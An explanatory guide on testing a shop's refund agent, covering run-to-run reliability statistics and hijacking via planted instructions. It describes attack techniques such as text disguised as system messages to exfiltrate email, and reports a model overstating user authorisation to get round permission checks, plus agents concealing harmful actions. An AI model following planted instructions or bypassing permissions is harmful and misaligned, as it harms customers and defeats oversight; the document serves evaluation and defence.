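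Most problems arose before the agent acted. In single-action runs where an agent tried to act, it did so too early 37% to 67% of the time. Once an agent had all the evidence, it usually acted correctly, succeeding at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

The researchers also removed a decisive record from 43 cases. Three agents still acted in about half of them. When the person making the request said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. We can't assume that a refund agent facing a plausible customer would do the same, but an assessor could easily test it.

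The agents never saw the researchers' lists of required evidence, so some failures may reflect a disagreement about how much checking is enough. A shop can avoid this problem by writing its required checks into the policy, so that the assessor can grade the agent on rules it was given.

### Does the test match production?

A result from the simulated shop is useful only if the agent would behave much the same way in the real one. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the agent the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, memory, guardrails and filters.

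The refund agent's permissions may differ between the test and production. If the test payment tool lacks production's $200 cap, the agent may pay out a $260 refund that the production software would have blocked. A cap that exists only in the test is a worse error, because it makes the agent look safer than it is. The agent's memory may also differ, since a made-up customer has no history, while the production agent may carry notes from months of complaints.

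Real systems are also untidy, so Baek and colleagues left irrelevant files and records in their environments to make the agent choose what to read. They mostly used local copies of common tools, which let them control the data and dates, but connected the agent to a live Slack workspace because Slack was hard to copy. The two institutes still got different results from the same tasks. Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's tasks in one environment and 35% in the other. Buyers should therefore be wary of comparing scores from different assessors, even on the same tasks.

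The simulated user is another weak point. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it started behaving like an assistant and offered to help the agent. In one of Korea's flight-booking runs, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated user invented one with a confirmation number. Giving the simulated user more background helped.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks with people, kept the same agent and grader, and found that the people behaved differently from the simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. An assessor could have a few people play the customer in a sample of the tasks and see whether the pass rate changes.

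The assessor also has to decide when to check the result. A payment service may accept a refund request in a second and complete or reject it an hour later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed the same tool calls while varying how long a change took to go through. Grading at the end of the run was right all 50 times when there was no delay, but wrong every time with a delay of even 25 milliseconds, because the grader checked before the change had happened.

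Late changes can also affect the next test. When two runs shared the same data, a delayed change from one altered the result of the other in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when the researchers kept the data separate or checked that they had reset it. They chose the delays themselves, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

Casheekar and Tangirala advise testers to let every relevant operation finish before grading, or to cancel it and confirm the cancellation. If testers can do neither, they should report the result as unresolved. τ-bench doesn't have this problem because its tools finish each change before they reply. The researchers reviewed ten public tests, and six had no description of what happens to unfinished work before grading. An assessor who tests the refund agent against a real payment service's trial version should say how long the grader waited before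 scoring the result.

### What public benchmarks seldom test

A buyer may find few public benchmarks that cover the shop's main worries. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 103 agent benchmarks found in a search of the research literature in October 2026. It flags 8 for authorisation (whether the agent was allowed to do what it did), 11 for consequential actions and 3 for the security of the agent's memory.

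The counts are rough because the researchers flagged topics from mentions in the text and treated unknown cases as absent, so they may have missed some tests. But they read the main types of benchmark more closely and found that few distinguish whether an agent can use a tool from who has to approve its use. In a typical benchmark, an agent that pays a $260 refund without approval could pass if $260 is the right amount.

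For the refund agent, the assessor will probably have to write that test. In one task, a customer with a valid $260 claim could insist on immediate payment. The agent should pass only if it sends the case to a person and no money moves before that person approves it.

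## Repeated runs: measuring how often the agent fails

Suppose the refund agent passes the $260 test by sending the case to a person. The assessor then resets the data and repeats the test, and the agent tries to pay the refund itself. The first result showed only that the agent can handle the case correctly, but the shop needs to know how often it does so.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

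A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs on the same email should be identical.

In practice, repeated runs at temperature zero often differ. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at each developer's suggested temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Even at zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across runs. The way computers round numbers can vary with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can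 change which one is selected.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, both at temperature zero, the agent had to add a small feature to Django, a package for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code. It searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other run, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

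Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the job only 82% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may notice and fix a mistake, or the mistake may spoil everything that depends on it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates these effects by scoring each tool call twice, once after a correct history and once after the agent's actual history, including its errors. The gap between the two scores shows how much earlier mistakes affect later calls.

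An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A buyer who saw only one run of each could have concluded that either model was clearly better, depending on the runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

If the assessor runs the kettle task ten times and the agent passes nine, two common scoring methods give very different results.

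pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with n runs and c successes, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Testers calculate the figure for each task and then average over the tasks. With n = 10, c = 9 and k = 5:

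pass@5 = 1 − C(1, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 0 ÷ 252 = 100%

pass^5 = C(9, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 126 ÷ 252 = 50%

There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs. Only one run failed, so every set of five includes at least one success, and pass@5 is 100%. Half of the sets include the failed run, so pass^5 is 50%.

If the agent's true success rate were exactly 90%, five new runs would all succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The formula gives 50% here because ten runs are a small sample. Its estimates would average 59% over many batches of ten, but the estimate for a single task is rough.

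The shop needs pass^5. If five customers write in about cracked kettles, it wants all five handled correctly, and it can't issue each refund several times and keep the best attempt. It should also ask for pass@1, the ordinary success rate, which lets it estimate how many failures to expect in a month.

pass@k makes sense when somebody can check several attempts before using one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts reliably gave a better program. It also makes sense for attackers, who can keep trying until something works.

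An average success rate can't replace pass^k, because two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed. For example, two agents might each succeed 90% of the time over ten kinds of refund. If one handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on the tenth, its pass^5 is 90%. If the other fails one time in ten on every kind, its pass^5 is about 59%. The shop can send the first agent's bad cases to a person, but it can't do that with the second because it can't tell in advance which refunds will go wrong.

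### How consistent agents are

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues ran the 507 business tasks from the previous section, including some refunds, 20 times with each of 18 models. With 20 runs per task, pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

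Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Opus 5 on single attempts and 30 points behind when every attempt has to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, so a vendor could make an agent built on it look excellent by quoting pass@20.

Opus 5 passed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. An agent with a 66.5% chance of passing every task would almost never do that on any of them, so much of Opus 5's failure rate must come from particular tasks it often fails. A shop could try to identify those tasks.

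The best models are also not fully consistent on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when a family counted as correct only if all 16 answers, four for each variant, were right.

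Here too, a small gap on single tries became a large one on the strict measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 to 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

These percentages don't carry over to the refund agent, because the questions don't involve tools or a long series of steps, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, so if the shop lets its agent judge photos of damaged goods, the assessor should submit the same photo several times.

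In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

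They measured the consistency of results by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging the scores over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it passes all five attempts or fails all five, so a buyer has to read this score alongside the success rate. In the researchers' example, an airline agent approves three of five identical refund requests. If approval was correct, p is 0.6 and the agent scores 0.04.

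Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers how well agents handle changed conditions and predict their own success, improved only slightly over the two years. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents handled simulated timeouts and error messages well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. An assessor should therefore repeat the kettle task with both the original complaint and reworded versions of it.

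The study used one harness per benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The researchers agree that an agent capable enough to succeed 100% of the time would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents fall well short of that on realistic tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A shop choosing between two agents has to decide whether a difference in their scores is real. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate from their own data that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. A 10-point improvement may show up in a single run.

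A single task needs more runs. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread among the six pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two agents using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Separating them reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

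*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between setups rather than luck. Across three tasks, the share was 39% with one run per setup and 76% with five.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) describes the variation between three runs of its agent as modest, but the standard deviation on its easy tasks was 6.5 percentage points, so a single run could still mislead a buyer.

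### What zero failures supports

The refund agent could pass all 200 of the assessor's tests and still have a failure rate above zero. An agent that fails once in a thousand requests will usually get through 200 without a mistake.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 200 passes in a row is (1 − p)^200. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

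When an agent passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the failure rate were any higher than the bound, the agent would pass every test less than 5% of the time.

A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month could therefore still see up to about 150 failures, though the real number could be zero. If the shop can tolerate no more than ten failures a month, it needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent of one another and resemble the requests that customers send.

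### When 5,000 simulations are really 240

The "5,000 simulations" advertised in a report may provide less evidence than 5,000 independent tests if the tester wrote 50 templates and had a program produce 100 variants of each. One template could be a customer whose purchase arrived broken, with the name, product and price changed each time. An agent that can handle a complaint about a broken kettle can probably handle one about a broken toaster, so the second test adds less information than the first.

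How much less depends on the correlation between variants of the same template. A correlation of 0 means that a failure on one variant gives no information about the others. A correlation of 1 means that all 100 pass or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average:

Effective sample size = total tests ÷ (1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation)

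With a correlation of 0.2, this is 5,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 240. The table shows the bounds that a perfect score on the 5,000 simulations would support at different correlations, for a shop with 10,000 requests a month. They are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average.

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a month |
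|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.09 | 505 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 1.2% | 125 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 580 |

An assessor who has seen no failures can't calculate the correlation from the test, because every result is the same. They have to get it from an earlier version of the agent or from similar tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation within a family of questions was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models.

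Results from exact repeats of a question can be more alike. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents on GAIA questions 64 times each and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. They also calculated that, under their assumptions about how much tasks differ, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of ten tasks.

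To estimate the overall failure rate, an assessor should write more templates before generating more variants. The assessor still needs to run each task more than once, because a single attempt per task isn't enough to calculate pass^5. For the refund agent, 100 different cases with five attempts each would probably be more useful than 5,000 variations on 50 templates. The report should give the number of templates along with the total.

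### Missing cases and costly failures

Repetition measures chance variation only on the cases the assessor chose. If no case involves a customer who paid partly with a gift card, running the set 100 times won't show how the agent splits that refund. Even results that look solid on one dataset may not hold on another. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained.

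Runs from a single afternoon also share the same model version and similar server conditions. Both can change later, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

A failure rate also counts every failure equally, however serious. At 1%, the shop would have 100 failures a month, which could mean 100 annoyed emails about missing receipts or $20,000 lost in $200 refunds to the wrong people. In the airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

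Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would still have a good average. They report how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how serious the violations are. An assessor could do the same for the refund agent by listing each failed run with the money it would have cost and any customer data it would have exposed.

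## Adversarial tests: hidden instructions and unauthorised actions

The simulated customers in the tests so far were honest, though some were pushy. The refund agent will also get email from people who want to steal from the shop, so an assessor has to simulate their attempts too.

An attacker could email a shop's agent a complaint about a kettle and include text telling it to send another customer's order history to an outside address. If the agent follows that instruction, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read. The attack works because the harness combines the shop's instructions and the customer's email into one input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should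 follow.

In a direct prompt injection, the user openly tries to get the model to break its rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. A vendor that quotes only the direct figure leaves out the attacks that are more likely to work on an agent that reads email.

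### How a hijacking test works

Many hijacking tests follow the design that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced. Each test pairs a legitimate task with something the attacker wants. For the refund agent, it could run as follows:

1. The assessor sets up the simulated shop and marks the places where an outsider could plant text, such as the body of an email.
2. The agent gets a legitimate task, which is to deal with a complaint about a cracked kettle.
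3. The assessor plants an instruction in the email. Its aim is to make the agent send out another customer's order history.
4. When the agent has finished, one program checks whether it handled the kettle correctly, and another checks the outbox for the order history.

AgentDojo has four simulated settings: office software, Slack, travel booking and banking. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The 2024 version has 97 legitimate tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900.

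Debenedetti and colleagues report three scores. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of tests in which the agent completes the legitimate task despite an attack, without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. A buyer needs the utility scores too, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were often easier to hijack, perhaps because the weaker ones couldn't complete the attacker's task either.

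Programs do all the grading. A model grader would have to read the planted text, which might hijack the grader as well.

The details of a hijacking test affect what it measures. InjecAgent, another benchmark, gives the agent a tool result that already contains the attack and checks what the agent does next. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that the agent doesn't have to reach that point in the course of a complete task. In AgentDojo, the agent has to choose its own tool calls from the start. Two versions of the same benchmark can also produce different results. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation, recorded an attack success rate of 31.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% on the original leaderboard, although both used the same type of attack and the agent's benign utility was almost the same.

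### Attackers adapt and try again

CAISI ran its experiments on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Newer models have since replaced it, so a buyer can't use the numbers to judge a current agent, but the method is still instructive.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team hadn't used to develop them.

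The 11% therefore reflected the age of the attacks more than the model's resistance. A developer can train a model to ignore every attack in a public collection, and the agent will then do well until somebody writes a new attack.

Attackers can also repeat themselves. CAISI took five attacker goals with an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt and tried each attack 25 times. The average rose to 80%. (The second figure is pass@k with k = 25.)

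If every attack had a 57% chance of working each time, independently of earlier attempts, 25 attempts would almost never all fail:

1 − (1 − 0.57)^25 > 99.9999%

An attack with a 10% chance of working on each attempt would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time. For the average to be as low as 80%, some of CAISI's attacks must have had almost no chance on any attempt. An attack with a 1% chance on each attempt, for example, fails all 25 times in 78% of cases. The average therefore doesn't show that repetition helped the attacker a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

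The number of attempts an assessor should allow depends on how the shop runs its agent. A thief can easily send 25 emails, but failed attempts leave traces. If the shop could block an address after the first suspicious message, the single-attempt figure would be more relevant, though blocking would help less against a thief with 25 addresses.

### What the attacker gets

An average attack success rate, like the failure rates in the previous section, doesn't reflect how serious each success is. CAISI's five goals included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and copying the user's largest files, deleting them and emailing a ransom demand. CAISI points out that a low success rate for stealing files doesn't make the theft safe to ignore, and recommends looking at the rate for each goal.

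Suppose an assessor tries to hijack the refund agent 100 times for each of three goals (the numbers are invented):

| Attacker's goal | Successes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent add an odd sentence to its reply | 40 | Embarrassment |
| Get a refund for an order with no valid claim | 6 | Up to $200 each time |
| Obtain another customer's address and orders | 2 | A data breach that the shop can't reverse |

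The average is 16%. If the vendor fixes only the odd sentences, the average falls below 3%, but the agent still loses as much money and data as before.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week hijacking competition with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

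Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a way to hijack Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios counted in the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Scores on other benchmarks didn't predict these differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a well-known set of science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

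Attacks that worked against the strongest model were also the most likely to work against the others. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. An assessor who tests the refund agent only with attacks that beat a weak model will therefore probably overestimate the agent's security.

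The percentages are lower than a shop might expect because an attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its message gave no sign of it in about half of those. If the refund agent pays a thief $200, the shop loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment, so the 16% is closer to what the shop needs to know.

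The success rate also depends on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions. Participants could experiment freely and then submit their best attacks for judging. The successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

In other ways the competition made hijacking easier than it would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. A thief writing to the refund agent would have to guess both. However, the thief could read the agent's reply and write again, while participants had to succeed within a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real use.

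Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026 with newer models. It has also started a bug bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. This setup is closer to what a buyer wants tested.

### Hijacking rates in system cards

Developers now publish hijacking results for new models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has some of the most detailed. On a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For most models from other developers, the chance with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

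Those attackers had been working on other models. Anthropic reports this benchmark only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, because a model that was a target faces attacks written for it and usually does worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the 0.1%, like CAISI's 11%, measures performance against attacks that nobody had adapted to the model.

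Anthropic's other tests give the attacker more help. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practises on the test scenarios. In the browser tests, the attacks come from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards. These scan what the agent reads for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous tool calls.

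| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

A vendor could truthfully tell the shop that attackers succeed against this model either 0.1% or 57% of the time. With safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 13% of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

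The coding figures are hard to interpret. Gray Swan trains the attacker on the same scenarios it uses for the test, which could make the rates too high. But it trains the attacker against earlier Claude models, so an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. CAISI's exercise instead adapted the attacks to the model being tested, then tried them on new tasks.

Many of the answers also came from a model other than Fable 5.1. When a safety filter flags a request, Anthropic's system can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Whenever the stronger coding attacker succeeded, the older model had answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. Testing this mixture makes sense because a customer would get the same one, but the assessor needs to record which model gave each answer.

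Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from February 2026, never worked in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

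A buyer can't safely compare one developer's rates with another's. According to a separate VentureBeat article, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and gave a robustness score in which higher is better. Cards also go out of date quickly. By November, Anthropic had announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

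### Testing the agent's permissions

A hijacking test shows whether an attacker can get the agent to attempt something harmful, and a permission test shows whether the attempt would work. Permission tests also cover cases with no attacker, since an honest customer or the agent itself may request something outside the agent's authority.

For the refund agent, the assessor could have a customer ask about somebody else's order, or claim that a supervisor has already approved a $260 refund. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could ask the agent to issue one. The assessor should also check whether the agent can split a $260 claim into payments of $200 and then $60, because a cap applied to each payment separately would allow both.

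The refund limit could be in the prompt, the tool router (the part of the harness that passes the model's tool calls to other software), or the payment service.

| Where the limit is | What happens to a $260 tool call | How the limit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The payment goes through | The model makes a mistake, or somebody persuades or hijacks it |
| Tool router | The router refuses to pass it on | The agent reaches the payment service another way, for example through a second tool |
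| Payment service | The service refuses to pay | The agent uses an account with a higher limit |

If the agent turns down a $260 request, the assessor still can't tell which row applies, because the model may just have followed its prompt. The assessor can bypass the model and send the $260 call to the router. If the router rejects it, the assessor can send the same request to a test copy of the payment service, using the agent's account. If the service pays, only the router prevents a hijacked agent from issuing a larger refund.

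The payment service can enforce a limit on the agent only if it can recognise the agent. The United Nations University (UNU) raises this problem with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Comet uses the user's logins, so other systems treat its actions as the user's. If the refund agent logs in as a manager who can refund $5,000, the payment service will apply the manager's limit and allow a $260 refund. The shop should give the agent its own account with its own limit.

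Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts claims of authority it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. While monitoring its staff's use of the model, the company also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

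An assessor can test for unauthorised actions by deliberately breaking the permission check. If the software that approves refunds returns an error, the refund agent should stop and escalate. An agent that looks for another way to pay the customer fails the test, even if the customer deserves the money.

The vendor may not have run tests like these. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that the tests in agents' code repositories were mostly conventional checks that an update hadn't broken anything. Tests of boundary violations and untrusted content were much less systematic. AIUC-1's requirements for tool calls may push vendors that want its certificate to do more of this testing.

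### Cases the test set leaves out

Passing a set of safety tests doesn't show that the set covers everything that could go wrong. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the tests use. If an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three, tool coverage is 30%. But as *AgentAssay* (2026) points out, a tool counts as covered after one trivial call. An assessor might test the refund agent's email tool by having the agent send a receipt, and never find out whether the agent will also send customer records to a stranger.

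In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what existing agent-safety benchmarks miss. They took four environments, such as email or online shopping, from each of three benchmarks. For each environment, they turned the benchmark's cases into a short list of rules that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour in them. A model then wrote 500 new cases, and they added the rules to the agent's prompt one by one. Cases that were still unsafe after the last rule counted as uncovered, meaning that fixing everything the benchmark tests for wouldn't have fixed them.

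In the shopping environment, 58% of the new cases were uncovered for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and 25% for one built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers' headline figure is more than 20% across the benchmarks, but the rates varied widely. For GPT-5, the strongest of the newer models they tried, the rates were 7% to 13% in five environments. These percentages are shares of the cases that one model wrote, and the total number of unsafe situations is unknown.

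The users in these cases were honest, though often vague or in a hurry. In one case, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. A refund agent handling two messages from one customer could make a similar mistake, and a test set containing only hijacking attempts wouldn't catch it.

The measure could wrongly count a case as uncovered when the model ignored a rule that did apply, because Chen and colleagues put the rules in the prompt. That would help explain why the rates were so much lower for GPT-5 than for weaker models. The researchers leave rules enforced by the tools to future work. A cap in the payment service would stop a $260 refund in a case nobody had anticipated, but not a $64 refund on the wrong order.

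### An outside audit of a browser agent

Few outside security audits of agent products are public. One is the security firm Trail of Bits' 2025 audit of Comet, a browser with an assistant that can read web pages, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity commissioned the audit before launching Comet, and Trail of Bits describes it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

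The auditors first wrote a threat model describing what an attacker could reach and how. They divided the system into the user's computer, which holds the browsing data and logins, and Perplexity's servers, which run the assistant. They then examined how the assistant's tools move data between the two, because an attacker who controls a tool call can use the same path.

They then found four attack techniques, which disguised the planted text as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. They used these techniques to build several working attacks. Each attack sent a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled.

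One attack worked only because the auditors had made typing errors. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent. A small change in an attack's wording can therefore change whether an agent passes the test, which is a good reason to vary the wording.

Trail of Bits' recommendations include separating trusted instructions from outside content and giving an agent only the permissions it needs. The refund agent needs to email only customers. If its email tool can send only to the address on the order, an attacker can't use it to send data to an outside address, whatever the planted text contains.

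The audit shows that the attacks were possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rate or retest results and refers readers to Perplexity for information about the fixes. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company find and close the gaps before launch.

Other researchers soon found more attacks. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe a hijacking attack on Comet that they found for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Tom's Hardware reports that Brave published this a month after Comet's launch, and that an attacker could use a planted Reddit post to take over a user's Perplexity account if the user asked for a summary of the page. In October 2025, Brave disclosed another attack that used text too faint for people to see in a screenshot, according to PPC Land. The audit may well have made Comet safer, but a clean retest would have covered only the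 attacks the auditors had found.

### What a low success rate supports

There is a serious case for ignoring attack success rates. Attackers broke all 13 models in the competition, and they kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until it ended. A new attack can raise the success rate from 11% to 81%. Dziemian (2026) adds in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that even a 0.5% success rate is high for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day. On this view, a shop should assume that somebody will hijack its agent, and should focus on limiting the damage.

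CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* accepts that every model failed but argues that the sharp differences between models can still help users choose. The competition data support this. The models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout, and the most resistant model also did best when the researchers tried everyone's successful attacks on it. Dziemian's point about scale also needs qualifying, because the 0.5% rate applies only to attacks, and most emails to a shop aren't attacks. If 100 of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly requests were attacks of the kind in the competition, about one would succeed every two months at that rate.

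The shop can reasonably use attack success rates to choose between agents if both faced the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, in a setting like its own. The ranking can change with the setting. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the rate was 0.28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.09% for Opus 5, but in the computer-use test it was 2.25% for Sonnet 5 and 0.18% for Opus 5.

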